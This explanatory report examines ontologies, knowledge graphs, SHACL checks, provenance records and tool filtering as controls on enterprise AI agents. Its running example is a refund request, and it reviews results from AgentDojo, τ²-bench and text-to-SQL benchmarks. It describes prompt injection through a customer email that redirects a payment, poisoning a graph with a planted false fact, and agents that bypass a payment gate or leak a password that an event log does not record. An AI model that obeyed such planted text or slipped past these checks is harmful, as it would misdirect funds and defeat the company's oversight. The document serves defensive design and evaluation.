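# Ontologies, knowledge graphs and provenance tracking as technical controls for enterprise AI agents

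## Enterprise agents, ontologies, knowledge graphs and provenance records

An enterprise agent is a language model that an organisation allows to read its data and call its software tools to complete tasks. Companies give these agents work that people used to do, such as answering customers, correcting records or paying refunds. The model produces its answers by predicting text. It can misread a policy or follow an instruction that a stranger planted in an email, so organisations put controls around it.

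Some of these controls rely on machine-readable descriptions of the business. An ontology defines the kinds of things in a domain, their relations and the rules that hold among them. A knowledge graph stores data about particular things as nodes and typed links. A provenance record shows which data, steps and actors produced a result. All three predate language-model agents and originally served other purposes.

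### The agent loop and a refund

An agent works in a loop. The application, which is ordinary software that the company writes or buys, sends the model a request with some context and a list of tools. Aalto University's *Function Calling and Tool Schemas* explains that a tool usually has a name, a description and a schema for its parameters. The model answers in plain text or with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The application runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then replies to the user or proposes another call. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides this exchange into five steps and assigns execution to the application. Because the model only proposes calls, the application's code can inspect each one before running it.

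Take a retailer whose agent handles refunds. A customer writes to ask for 800 euros back on order 1042. The parcel arrived 12 days ago and the customer paid from account A, but the email asks the retailer to send the money to account B. The retailer's policy has three rules:

- the delivery took place within the last 30 days;
- a manager approves any refund above 500 euros;
- the money goes only to the account that paid.

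No manager has approved this refund. An agent that simply does what the email asks would propose a call like this:

`issue_refund(order=1042, amount=800, account=B)`

The payment meets the delivery rule. It doesn't yet meet the approval rule, but it would if a manager approved it. It breaks the account rule, and under the policy as written no approval can override that. The retailer's software should refuse the payment to account B and hold a corrected call, with account A, until a manager approves it.

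The call itself contains little of the information needed to reach that conclusion. It has no delivery date, no approval and no sign of where "B" came from. *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that checks agents' actions against an ontology, describes this as a general problem. A tool call exposes a function name and some arguments, but not necessarily the conditions on which the action depends or the evidence for them, so a check has to get those elsewhere.

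The company can intervene at five points in the loop.

| Point | What a control can do there | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Select, label or remove what the model reads | Add the refund policy to the prompt; mark the email as outside text |
| Set of tools | Limit the functions the model can request | Offer a refund function that has no account argument and always pays the original account |
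| Action | Allow, change, hold or reject a proposed call | Reject account B; hold the corrected call for a manager |
| Output | Check the reply before it leaves | Stop a message that promises payment to B |
| Record | Keep what happened and how the parts connect | Store the email, the order data, the result of the check and the approval |

A guardrail is any check outside the model that can alter, block or escalate what an agent receives, says or does. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* distinguishes automatic checks on inputs, outputs and tools from human review, which pauses the run until a person or a policy approves or rejects a sensitive action. A gate is a deterministic guardrail that allows or rejects a proposed tool call before it runs, and it always gives the same result for the same call and data.

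Tuan and Sanyal (2026) argue in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* that companies cover the five points unevenly, with current enterprise systems constraining what goes into the model far more than what comes out of it. Their main example is Foundation AgenticOS, a commercial platform with which Tuan is affiliated. It places up to 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of ontology definitions in the prompt by default, filters the tools an agent can see, and requires human authorisation for sensitive operations, but it does not yet check the model's answers against the ontology. One platform is limited evidence for a claim about a whole industry. However, the refund case shows how the gap they describe could arise, since a model with all three rules in its prompt can still propose account B.

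### What an ontology and a knowledge graph contain

Businesses usually adopt an ontology because their systems use different words for the same thing. TechTarget's *Data ontologies are foundational for usable AI outputs*, a trade-press article, gives the example of a person who appears as a "customer" in the sales system, a "counterparty" in fraud detection and a "subject" in the compliance system. With an ontology, each system maps its own records to one shared definition. The retailer's ontology would define orders, refunds, accounts and managers, as well as relations between them, such as the link between an order and the account that paid for it. It could also state that any refund above 500 euros counts as a large refund.

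A knowledge graph then holds the facts. The common format is the triple, which consists of a subject, a predicate and an object. With the proposed refund as `refund77`, part of the retailer's graph might look like this:

```
order1042    type          Order
order1042    deliveredOn   2026-09-25
order1042    paidFrom      accountA
refund77     type          Refund
refund77     refundOf      order1042
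refund77     amount        800
refund77     payTo         accountB
```

To test the account rule, software starts at the refund, follows `refundOf` to the order and `paidFrom` to account A, and compares that account with the one in `payTo`. The graph doesn't contain the 12 days, so software has to calculate them from the delivery date and the request date, 7 October.

Logicians call the general definitions in an ontology the TBox (for "terminological") and the facts about individual cases the ABox (for "assertional"). The definition of a large refund belongs in the TBox, and the seven triples above belong in the ABox. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks similarly describes the ontology as a blueprint and the knowledge graph, which an agent queries, as that blueprint filled with the company's data.

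The division matters for control because the two halves can have different write permissions. Xiong and colleagues freeze the TBox before deployment. During a run, the agent's verified results can update only that run's ABox and a separate record of the task's progress, so something that happens in one refund conversation cannot become a rule for the next. If a retailer let its agent write to both halves, a persuasive email might lead the agent to change the retailer's policy.

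A semantic layer standardises business measures and the queries that compute them, so that two departments asking for last month's refunds get the same total. Unlike an ontology, it does not normally hold a rule that ties a refund to the account that paid. Thoughtworks thinks that a well-kept semantic layer gives most companies much of what they want for analytics and retrieval, and that full ontologies are worth building for narrower work: following several links in a row, checking constraints automatically, or integrating data across domains. The refund policy involves some of all three, since it draws on delivery, payment and staff data, but three rules of this size would also fit in a few lines of ordinary code. An ontology becomes more worthwhile as more rules, tools and systems have to share the same definitions.

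Enterprise ontologies long predate enterprise AI agents. The Toronto Virtual Enterprise project (TOVE) dates from the 1990s, and the EDM Council, an industry association, maintains the Financial Industry Business Ontology (FIBO). Tuan and Sanyal point out that the designers of such ontologies wanted to integrate data and let systems exchange it without loss of meaning, not to constrain AI agents. An ontology for data exchange can define an order or a loan precisely without describing actions, such as what must be true before a refund and what changes after it. Xiong and colleagues had to add relations for these conditions and effects. The standard ontology language also treats missing facts in a way that suits data exchange but causes problems when the language is used as a control.

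### Missing facts in OWL and SHACL

OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard. A program called a reasoner takes definitions and facts written in OWL and derives what follows from them. Under OWL's open-world assumption, the reasoner treats a statement missing from the data as unknown rather than false. This makes sense when facts are spread across many systems, because an approval missing from one database may well be recorded in another.

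Suppose the retailer states in OWL that every large refund has a manager who approved it, and the graph contains the 800-euro refund but no approval. The reasoner raises no alarm, though most people would expect one. It infers that some manager approved the refund but is not named in the data. A contradiction would appear only if someone had also stated that no manager approved it.

OWL also does not assume that two names refer to different things. If the ontology allows each refund at most one destination account, and the data list both A and B as the destination, the reasoner infers that A and B are the same account unless someone has stated that they differ. This inference is useful for merging duplicate customer records but dangerous in a payment control, because the reasoner treats the two accounts as one instead of reporting a conflict.

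SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, does a different job. It became a W3C recommendation in July 2017, and Bonino (2022), in *Shapes Constraint Language*, a lecture at the University of Twente, lists it under the closed-world assumption, on which whatever the data do not contain does not hold. A SHACL processor takes two inputs: a data graph, and a shapes graph that sets out conditions on the data. It returns a validation report. The two languages can express what looks like the same approval rule:

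```
OWL     every LargeRefund has some approvedBy link to a Manager
SHACL   for every LargeRefund, count approvedBy links: minimum 1
```

The SHACL version counts values, and under the W3C standard a count below the minimum produces a validation result. For the refund, the report would show that the data do not conform and identify the refund, the kind of constraint that failed and, normally, the property that lacks a value. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) uses the same check for a university rule that students must register before classes begin, so a student without a registration link is reported as a violation.

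A shape that counts values can wrongly flag data recorded under a different name. In one of the W3C standard's examples, a shape requires a `name`, and a node that has only a `givenName` fails. Similarly, if the retailer's managers record approvals in a field called `signedOffBy`, a shape that counts `approvedBy` will flag every one of their refunds. It is worse when a shape misses a large refund that has no approval. A shape applies only to its targets, and the triples above label `refund77` as a `Refund`, not as a `LargeRefund`, so a processor that looks for large refunds finds none and reports that the data conform. An OWL reasoner can derive from the amount that this is a large refund, and SHACL can then check for the approval. The standard allows processors to use inferred facts of this kind but does not require it, so somebody has to make sure the inference happens.

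A system can also keep an ontology for its definitions and apply a closed-world assumption when it decides whether to act. In Xiong and colleagues' approach, any condition that an action requires but the system has not verified in the current run counts as missing, and the action has to wait.

A company cannot tell from the word "ontology" which behaviour it will get. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (working draft, August 2026) notes that one can also think of a shapes graph as a domain model or an ontology. A buyer who hears that a product "uses an ontology" should ask what the product does when the approval is missing.

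### Describing a rule and enforcing it

An ontology describes what the company allows, but only a check at runtime enforces it. A validation report, an OWL definition or a policy paragraph in the model's prompt does not stop a payment. By Thoughtworks' demanding standard, a rule binds when a deterministic runtime tests it and acts on the result, and the company can show that the test took place. Thoughtworks is a consultancy with an interest in this kind of work, but its argument is more credible here because it goes against the larger claims that people make for ontologies.

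TechTarget claims that agents grounded in an OWL ontology apply a defined rule to decide whether a transaction meets a threshold, rather than estimating. This is correct if a reasoner or a gate evaluates the rule and the application acts on the result. If the application only pastes the definition into the prompt, the model is still predicting text, although from a better prompt.

The retailer could apply its account rule in several ways. It could put the rule in the prompt, where the agent may follow it most of the time but nothing stops the agent when it does not. It could run a SHACL check over the day's refunds every night and learn the next morning that 800 euros went to account B. Or it could put a gate in front of the payment function that looks up the account that paid for order 1042, compares it with the account in the call, and rejects the call before any money moves if the two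 differ. The rule might be worded identically in all three designs. The gate works only if every payment passes through it, so an agent that can also write directly to the payments database can bypass it.

### Provenance and the limits of a record

Showing that a check took place requires a record. In these systems, provenance is a record of which data, steps and actors produced a result or an action, and how they are linked. W3C's PROV model builds such records from entities, activities and agents. An ordinary log tends to lack these links. It might list an incoming email, a tool call and a payment, each with a time. A provenance record would add that the value "B" in the call came from the email, that account A came from the order database, and that a named manager approved this refund for this amount. An auditor could then see that the payment's destination came from outside the company.

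To justify a payment, someone has to compare its record with the rules in force at the time and find that the payment met them. A record alone does not justify an action. For example, a complete and accurate record of the payment to B would document a breach of policy.

The record also contains only what its designers chose to include. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, propose treating an agent's run as a log of events and stating rules over that log, so that developers can check behaviour before, during and after execution. They acknowledge that these rules can miss actions the log does not represent. Suppose the log can record only reading and sending email, and the rule requires the agent to read a message and then reply to its sender. An agent that reads the message, leaks a password and then replies has satisfied the rule, because the log has no event for the leak. One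 remedy they suggest is to forbid by default every action that the designers have not explicitly modelled.

Their other example concerns the timing of events under a rule that nobody may acquire a resource twice without a release in between. An agent acquires a resource and hands the work to a sub-agent. Depending on how the logging software translates the run, the log places the first agent's release before the sub-agent starts or after it finishes, so the same run can appear to satisfy the rule or break it. The retailer could have the same problem with approvals. If its software logs an approval when the manager opens the request rather than when she confirms it, the log could show an approval before every payment, including payments that went out before she had decided.

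### Prompt injection and two test environments

Prompt injection is text in outside content that a model treats as an instruction. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, trace it to the fact that language models operate directly on text and have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data. The line about account B in the customer's email could come from an attacker who has broken into the mailbox or from an honest customer who has changed banks. A filter that scans emails for malicious text has to tell these cases apart, even though the two emails may be identical. A gate avoids this problem by comparing the account in the call with the account that paid.

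Researchers use simulated companies to measure how agents behave in such situations. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) simulate customer service under a written policy in *τ²-Bench*. Most of them work at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents. The agent has to follow the policy while helping a customer played by a second language model. The retail part has 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks, and gives the agent six tools that read data and seven that change it. There are also airline and telecom parts. In the telecom part, the simulated customer has tools too and can, for example, switch off airplane mode on a mock phone. Depending on the task, the scoring software checks the final state of the database, what the agent communicated, or which actions it took.

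τ²-bench contains no attacker, so it measures whether an agent keeps to the rules when nobody is trying to make it break them. The simulated customers are also imperfect. Barres and colleagues report an error rate of 40% for the customer simulator in the retail part, which they took over from an earlier benchmark, with critical errors at 12%. The telecom figures are 16% and 6%. A failed retail task is therefore not always the agent's fault, and a small difference between two controls on this benchmark deserves some suspicion.

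AgentDojo, from ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs, also tests how agents handle an attacker. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. The 97 user tasks are ordinary requests, such as paying a bill from a file. Each setting also has a list of attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account, and the attack text is placed in data that the agent will read while doing the user's task. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 security tests. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated system to check whether the user's task was completed and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

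The attack success rate is the share of these tests in which the attacker achieves their goal. An agent that refuses every request would score zero, so AgentDojo also measures how many user tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any given attack but is not robust, and they designed AgentDojo so that others could add attacks aimed at a particular defence. A success rate of zero against the built-in attacks is weaker evidence of robustness than a low rate against attackers who knew how the defence worked and had time to look for a way past it.

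## Answering business questions from a knowledge graph

The refund gate needs only one fact from the graph, which is the account that paid for the order. Managers ask questions that draw on many facts, usually without knowing how the company stores them. An agent can turn such a question into a database query, but a wrong query often returns an answer that looks right. Researchers have therefore put much of their effort into catching wrong queries before anyone relies on the results.

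### From the question to the facts

Suppose the retailer's finance director asks, "Which managers approved refunds above 500 euros on orders from Lyon?" The agent first links the words of the question to the graph. "Approved" corresponds to the relation `approvedBy`, and the agent must match "Lyon" to one particular node. The retailer may have two warehouses, a shop and thousands of customers in Lyon. If the agent picks the wrong warehouse, the director gets the wrong managers even if every later step is correct.

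*KG2Cypher* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this linking as difficult in Korean company graphs, because people type short, search-style questions and paraphrase the graph's terms. The team, most of whom work at the internet company NAVER, trained a model on questions generated from facts already in the graph. Its F1 score, which penalises both missing and wrong results, rose from 0.70 to 0.92 on questions about companies.

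The agent then writes a query. SPARQL is the W3C's query language for graphs made of triples, and Cypher is a common alternative for other graph databases. In simplified SPARQL, the director's question becomes:

```
SELECT ?name WHERE {
  ?refund   refundOf     ?order .
  ?order    shippedFrom  warehouseLyon1 .
  ?refund   amount       ?amount .
  ?refund   approvedBy   ?manager .
  ?manager  name         ?name .
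  FILTER (?amount > 500)
}
```

The words with question marks are variables, and the database finds every combination of values that matches every line of the query. An agent can also follow links one at a time, from the warehouse to its orders and from each order to its refunds. This suits questions where the agent cannot know the path in advance, but in this example the model might have to read thousands of orders.

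The agent's answer should include the facts behind it, for example that Claire Martin approved refund 81, that the refund was for 640 euros, and that it belongs to an order from the first Lyon warehouse. The query above returns only names, so the agent would also have to request the refund and the order. The director can check those facts, but they don't show her whether the list is complete. If another manager's approvals are in the `signedOffBy` field, the query misses that manager's refunds and the list omits her without warning.

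### How an ontology check finds a wrong query

Now suppose the model writes `?order approvedBy ?manager`. It is an easy mistake, since people do talk about approving an order. The retailer's ontology, however, gives each relation a domain, which is the kind of thing it starts from, and a range, which is the kind of thing it leads to:

```
refundOf      domain Refund    range Order
approvedBy    domain Refund    range Manager
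shippedFrom   domain Order     range Warehouse
```

The first line of the query declares `?order` to be an Order, but the faulty line requires it to be a Refund. Ordinary software can find this conflict without running the query or calling a model, and report it in a sentence: "`approvedBy` has domain Refund, but `?order` is an Order, which is not a kind of Refund."

Allemang and Sequeda (2024), in *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, used such messages in a repair loop. Their system sends the language model the faulty query and the list of problems, without repeating the question or the ontology, and requests a new version. The message names the relation and the variable that do not fit, so the model can move `approvedBy` to `?refund`. The system then checks the new query. If three repairs fail, it reports the answer as unknown.

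An OWL reasoner would infer from the domain of `approvedBy` that the order is also a refund, so it would not treat the faulty line as an error. The check therefore has to assume that two classes are separate unless the ontology makes one a subclass of the other. Allemang and Sequeda acknowledge that OWL does not guarantee this separation.

The check also doesn't compare the query with the director's question. It would flag an error if the agent had linked "Lyon" to the shop, because `shippedFrom` leads to a warehouse, but not if the agent had linked it to the wrong warehouse. If the ontology also had a relation `requestedBy` from refunds to managers, a query that used `requestedBy` instead of `approvedBy` would pass too.

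### The insurance benchmark of 2023 and its follow-up

The best-known evidence for querying a graph is *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob, 2023), which tested GPT-4 on 43 questions about an insurance business. In one condition, the model received the definitions of 13 database tables and wrote SQL, the standard query language for relational databases. In the other, it received an ontology of the same business and wrote SPARQL, which software translated into SQL. Both conditions used a single prompt without examples, and software scored each query by comparing its result with that of an expert's query.

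Over repeated runs, direct SQL was right 16.7% of the time and the graph version 54.2%. On questions that needed more than four tables, direct SQL was never right, while the graph version was right in a little over a third of runs. GPT-4's incorrect SQL contained columns, values and joins that did not exist or did not fit the database, while its incorrect SPARQL used real relations but followed them in the wrong direction or skipped a step.

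All three authors worked at data.world, a company that sells data software built on knowledge graphs. The test tables held only a few rows each. A larger problem is that the ontology gave the model information about the business that the table definitions lacked, and a ready-made mapping connected it to the tables. Sequeda and colleagues anticipate the objection that a model with more context will obviously do better, and reply that nobody had measured by how much. That is fair, but their design cannot show whether the graph itself helped or whether any clear description of the business would have done the same. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau, 2026) gives some support to the second explanation. In a paired test, whether the model had a document of business definitions explained essentially all of the significant variation in accuracy.

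The 2024 follow-up kept GPT-4 and the insurance data and added the check and the repair loop. The first query passed the check and gave the right answer in 42.88% of cases. With repairs, the figure rose to 72.55%. The system answered "unknown" in another 8%, which left 19.44% of answers wrong with no warning. About 30% of the repairs dealt with queries that returned an internal identifier, which would mean nothing to a business user. Some of the improvement therefore came from more readable results and had little to do with the insurance knowledge in the ontology. Allemang and Sequeda also had a commercial interest, since data.world sells a product that contains both the check and the repair loop.

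### What newer models score

GPT-4 is more than three years old, and models have since become much better at SQL. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, ran 11 of the insurance questions 20 times each with newer models. Both work at dbt Labs, whose semantic layer was one of the two methods tested. With a semantic layer, the model chooses from a list of defined measures and categories, and software then builds the SQL.

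| Model and data | Direct SQL | Semantic layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023, original tables | 32.7% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2026, original tables | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 2026, original tables | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2026, three tables added | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 2026, three tables added | 84.1% | 100.0% |

On the original tables, the gap shrank from about 28 points to about 8. dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark* explains that three of the 11 questions need joins that the semantic layer cannot express. The semantic layer returned an error message for those three every time and answered the other eight correctly every time. Direct SQL attempted all 11 and sometimes returned wrong numbers that looked plausible. For a figure that goes to an auditor, an error message is much better than a plausible wrong number. Both methods improved after a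 language model designed three extra tables that joined existing ones.

The test's 11 public questions are too few to rank products, and a buyer learns little from another perfect score once several products score near 100%. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) reports 220 correct answers out of 220 for a rival vendor's pipeline without a hand-built semantic layer.

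The dbt Labs test also had no knowledge graph. *From SQL to Knowledge Graphs* (2026) compares an agent that writes Cypher with one that writes SQL. The Cypher agent scored 90.43% against 72.66% on easy questions, and 81.98% against 77.78% on medium ones. The gap shrinks from about 18 points to about 4, although the paper describes it as more pronounced on the medium questions. Another agent judged the answers, so a difference of 4 points is weak evidence.

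Real company databases are also much larger than 13 tables. *ESQ-Bench* (2026) includes a banking schema with 177 tables, where successive generations of software have left four versions of the customer (CUSTOMER, PARTY, CLIENT and COUNTERPARTY). In *EntSQL* (2026), which gives models long business documents along with the database, the best average accuracy on 1,066 English questions is 15.9%. Models did better when they were given the relevant knowledge directly, so part of the difficulty is finding it. A graph can help with that even if the agent still writes SQL. The system in *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (2025) builds a knowledge graph from table definitions, documentation, code and past queries, and uses it to interpret the data.

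*AgentOnto* (Pan, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent gain. It tested GPT-5.6 Terra on 606 requests about development statistics and air quality. For 150 of them, the right response was to ask for clarification or say that the data could not support an answer. The model handled 23.3% of requests correctly with only the database schema and 51.4% with an ontology in the prompt. In the full system, the model wrote a plan, and software checked it against the same ontology and turned valid plans into queries. Accuracy rose to 95.9%, and the share of returned answers that were wrong fell from 50.9% to 5.5%.

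Such a large difference needs an independent test. Pan and colleagues built both the system and the benchmark, three of the five researchers work at a company, and a related OpenAI model prepared the reference answers. The full system also changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the check. When the system had to build its own ontology first, accuracy was 87.5%.

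### False alarms and the errors that checks miss

A check can also reject a correct query and lead the agent to change it. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake. In its main test, seven current models each attempted 210 questions three times, querying UniProt, a public protein database. Unlike GPT-4 in the insurance benchmark, these agents could run queries and see the results before answering.

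The checks based on UniProt's published ontology flagged 18.9% of the wrong answers and 16.8% of the correct ones. Only 17.1% of the flagged answers were wrong, compared with 15.5% of all answers, which is the rate random flagging would achieve. Checks based on an ontology that software derived from the data flagged only 3.5% of the correct answers, but also only 8.2% of the wrong ones.

Orzechowski and colleagues also reran the eight rules from 2024, which flagged 87.8% of the wrong answers and 90.2% of the correct ones. This was probably not a fair test of the two rules about readable output, because agents in this test submitted identifiers in their answers. The other six rules flagged 34.8% of the wrong answers and 22.1% of the correct ones, which is better than chance, but 22.1% is still a high rate of false alarms.

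Two annotators examined a sample of false alarms from the published ontologies and agreed on the cause of 28. In 17 cases, the query used a term that the data contained but the ontology did not declare. In the other 11, the check had treated missing information as a violation. The check also raised false alarms on a company graph, where it flagged between 20.5% and 25.9% of the correct answers from each of the six models with enough correct answers to measure. The retailer could find many such gaps before deployment by running the check over queries it already knows are correct.

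Most of the undetected wrong answers came from queries that followed the wrong path through the graph or applied the wrong filter. The researchers also deliberately damaged correct queries. When they replaced one item with another of the same type, as with the two Lyon warehouses, the published ontology caught 3.1% of the changes. A much simpler rule, under which the agent tries again whenever a query returns nothing, caught 79.2% of all the damaged queries with no false alarms. But it caught only 2.5% of the agents' real mistakes, because the faulty queries nearly always returned something plausible.

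When the published ontology flagged an answer, one retry fixed 28.3% of the flagged wrong answers and spoiled 1.0% of the flagged correct ones. An error message that named the broken rule did no measurably better than "Please re-check your answer", although the true difference could be about three points either way. The median retry used roughly 66,000 tokens and took 46 seconds. In the set-up the researchers thought developers were most likely to use, retries raised accuracy on UniProt by one point. On the company graph, the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.8, fell by 3.8 points.

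This conflicts less directly with the 2024 result than it first appears to, because GPT-4 wrote its query without testing it and made many errors that a type check could find. An agent that can test its own queries has already removed many of those errors, and a check is less useful when few answers are wrong. On human-written questions for UniProt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 11.8%, compared with 95.6% on the generated ones, and the check's flags beat random flags by 8.7 points on the human-written questions. The flags did no better than random on human-written questions about Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions.

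Readable names had a far larger effect than any check. When Orzechowski and colleagues replaced the names in Rhea with meaningless codes, Sonnet's accuracy on generated questions dropped from 96.0% to 68.3% and Qwen3.8's from 92.1% to 30.0%. Familiarity may explain part of the drop, since some models could write correct Rhea queries from memory. Still, models will probably answer less accurately at a company whose tables carry codes from an old mainframe.

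### Building a graph from documents

Much of a company's knowledge is in contracts, emails and manuals that nobody has turned into triples. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches relevant text or data and adds it to the prompt before the model answers. The basic version splits documents into chunks and retrieves those that best match the question.

GraphRAG first builds a graph by using a language model to extract entities and the links between them from documents. Software then groups related entities into clusters. *Cog-RAG* (2025) describes how the system writes a report on each cluster. To answer a question, the system can retrieve entities, links and reports as well as passages from the documents.

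A knowledge graph should help when the answer is spread over many documents. If a director asks why customers return shoes, no single email contains the answer, but a report on a cluster of complaints might. A graph is less useful for finding how many days customers have to return them, because one sentence in the policy answers that and the graph only adds steps at which the system can lose the sentence. *Hyper-RAG* (2025) warns that turning text into a graph often loses substantial information, though the paper is also proposing a replacement.

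OG-RAG, short for ontology-grounded RAG, starts from an existing ontology of the field. It maps facts from the documents onto the ontology's concepts and retrieves small groups of related facts. For a complaint, a group might contain the order, the carrier, the delivery date and the damage. The ontology keeps the extraction consistent, but details that don't fit any of its concepts will probably be lost.

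The evidence for graphs in this role is mixed. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) notes that in empirical studies GraphRAG often fails to outperform plain retrieval on many language tasks. It also criticizes existing tests for using easy questions and lacking specialist documents, so the tests may understate what a graph can do on harder company material. GraphRAG certainly costs more, however, because a model has to process the whole collection before the first question and new documents as they arrive. A company whose staff mostly ask questions that one passage can answer would gain little from that spending.

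### False facts in the graph

A graph built from documents also takes in any false claims in them. Someone who can add a document to the collection may be able to plant a false claim in the graph. Suppose an email states that account B paid for order 1042, and the extraction step adds `order1042 paidFrom accountB` to the graph. The triple passes a type check because it links an order to an account, as the ontology requires. If it replaces the true record and someone requests a refund to account B, the accounts match and the refund gate allows the payment.

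A planted fact can do more lasting damage than a malicious instruction in a single email, because every later query can use it. It also appears without the wording or sender that might have made a reader suspicious. The retailer can reduce the risk by accepting `paidFrom` links only from its payment system, storing the source of every triple, and keeping claims from emails separate from its own records. If the true link to account A is still in the graph, a SHACL rule that allows only one paying account per order will also report the conflict.

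## Giving the agent ontology definitions and a filtered set of tools

A company can also use its ontology before the agent starts work by adding the relevant definitions to the prompt and offering only the tools that suit the task. Tuan and Sanyal describe a commercial platform that does both, Foundation AgenticOS (FAOS), which has more than 650 specialised agents across 21 industries. In their tests, agents given the ontology did not, on the whole, do better than agents given similar knowledge in ordinary paragraphs.

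### Three ontologies and a token budget

FAOS splits its ontology into three parts. The role ontology describes how people in a particular job make decisions, which figures they watch and what they may approve. The domain ontology holds the industry's terms, regulations and business measures, and the values of those measures that count as healthy. The interaction ontology describes who hands a case to whom, which documents go with it, who must approve it and where it goes if it exceeds someone's authority.

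For the retailer, the role ontology might let the agent approve refunds of up to 500 euros. The rule about the paying account would belong in the domain ontology, and the step that sends larger refunds to a manager in the interaction ontology.

When a request arrives, the software loads the ontology for the customer's industry and merges in the customer's own changes. It then selects the definition of the agent's role, the parts of the domain ontology that fit the request, and the handovers and approvals that involve that role. It writes these in ordinary language and adds them to the prompt, up to a default limit of 2,000 tokens. If the text is too long, the software prioritizes the role, then the domain, then the handovers and approvals.

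In the refund case, the step that sends large refunds to a manager would be among the first things cut under that order. The agent might still read that it can approve only 500 euros, but not what to do with a request for 800 euros. *Ontology-Amplified Distillation and Contextuality Auditing for Sovereign Enterprise Language Models* (Tuan, 2026) describes a FAOS component with a tighter limit of 800 tokens. This component never cuts the role or the regulations, which have their own section. It still drops the interaction section first, so a company's own approval steps are less protected than regulations.

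### Scoring and hiding tools

FAOS has more than 600 registered tools, which Tuan and Sanyal call skills, and showing an agent all of them would use a lot of tokens. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic in which the definitions of 58 tools took about 55,000 tokens. Long lists also lead to mistakes. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), a model shown every tool chose the right one 92.4% of the time from a pool of 15 and 78.2% from a pool of 640. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites earlier findings that accuracy also falls when the tools resemble one another.

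FAOS gives each tool a tag that marks its place in the domain hierarchy, such as `retail.payments.refunds`. It then ranks the tools by a weighted sum:

```
score = w1 × text match + w2 × domain match
      + w3 × capability match + w4 × role match
```

The domain match is 1 if the tool and the request have the same tag, 0.5 if the tool's tag is above the request's tag in the hierarchy, and 0 otherwise. Tuan and Sanyal do not publish the weights, so the example below assumes 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. It also uses invented values for the other matches and a request tagged `retail.payments.refunds`.

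| Tool and tag | Text | Domain | Capability | Role | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund`, in `retail.payments.refunds` | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| `look_up_payment`, in `retail.payments` | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| `refund_supplier`, in `retail.purchasing` | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.44 |

The first score is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.84. The supplier tool matches the word "refund" just as well but comes last because it belongs to another part of the business. It still has a score, so the agent will see it if the platform shows enough of the ranked tools.

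The formula is sensitive to how the software tags the request. If the software uses the broader tag `retail.payments`, the tag of `issue_refund` lies below the request's tag, so that tool's domain match falls to 0 and its score falls to 0.54. The score of `look_up_payment` rises to 0.72. `issue_refund`, the tool the agent needs, drops to second place because the request's tag is correct but too general.

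Before ranking tools, FAOS removes those whose quality rating is too low for their field. Regulated fields such as fintech and healthcare have higher thresholds, and a tool with several tags must meet the highest one that applies. If the threshold were 0.6 for retail and 0.8 for fintech, FAOS would remove a payment tool rated 0.7 and tagged with both. Tuan and Sanyal call this a formal safety guarantee, but it depends on correct tagging. If someone forgets the fintech tag, the same tool passes. The rating also applies to the tool as a whole, so a refund tool with an excellent rating can still send money to the wrong account.

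*ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu, 2026) argues that tools should not be chosen by relevance alone, because a relevant tool may be needed only later. In the refund case, `issue_refund` is relevant from the customer's first sentence, but the agent shouldn't use it before looking up who paid. Babu's method works out which tool the task needs next and shows the agent only that one. In tests with 102 tasks, 100 tools and four models, this used about 90% fewer tokens than showing every tool, and it succeeded as often as the strongest related method.

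These studies support the general idea of showing an agent fewer tools, but they did not test the FAOS formula. Tuan and Sanyal did not test it either. Their experiment varied the model's input and whether a quality judge rated the answer.

### The experiment

Tuan and Sanyal used 50 tasks, ten for each of five industries: fintech, insurance, healthcare, Vietnamese banking and Vietnamese insurance. The tasks asked the agent to explain a term, interpret a business figure, apply a regulation or analyse a situation from the point of view of a particular job. Each model attempted every task three times under each of four conditions:

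- **Ungrounded:** a basic system prompt with no industry knowledge.
- **Text:** eight selected paragraphs about the industry, about 2,000 tokens in total, from the same documents that define the ontology.
- **Ontology:** structured definitions from the role, domain and interaction ontologies.
- **Ontology and judge:** the same definitions, plus a quality judge that rates the finished answer and flags poor ones for escalation.

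Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 4 26B each completed 600 runs, for a total of 1,800. Claude Sonnet 4 also scored all the answers from 0 to 1. The ontology prompts were 2,800 to 3,200 tokens long, well above the platform's default limit, so the results do not show how an agent performs when the platform cuts the definitions to fit.

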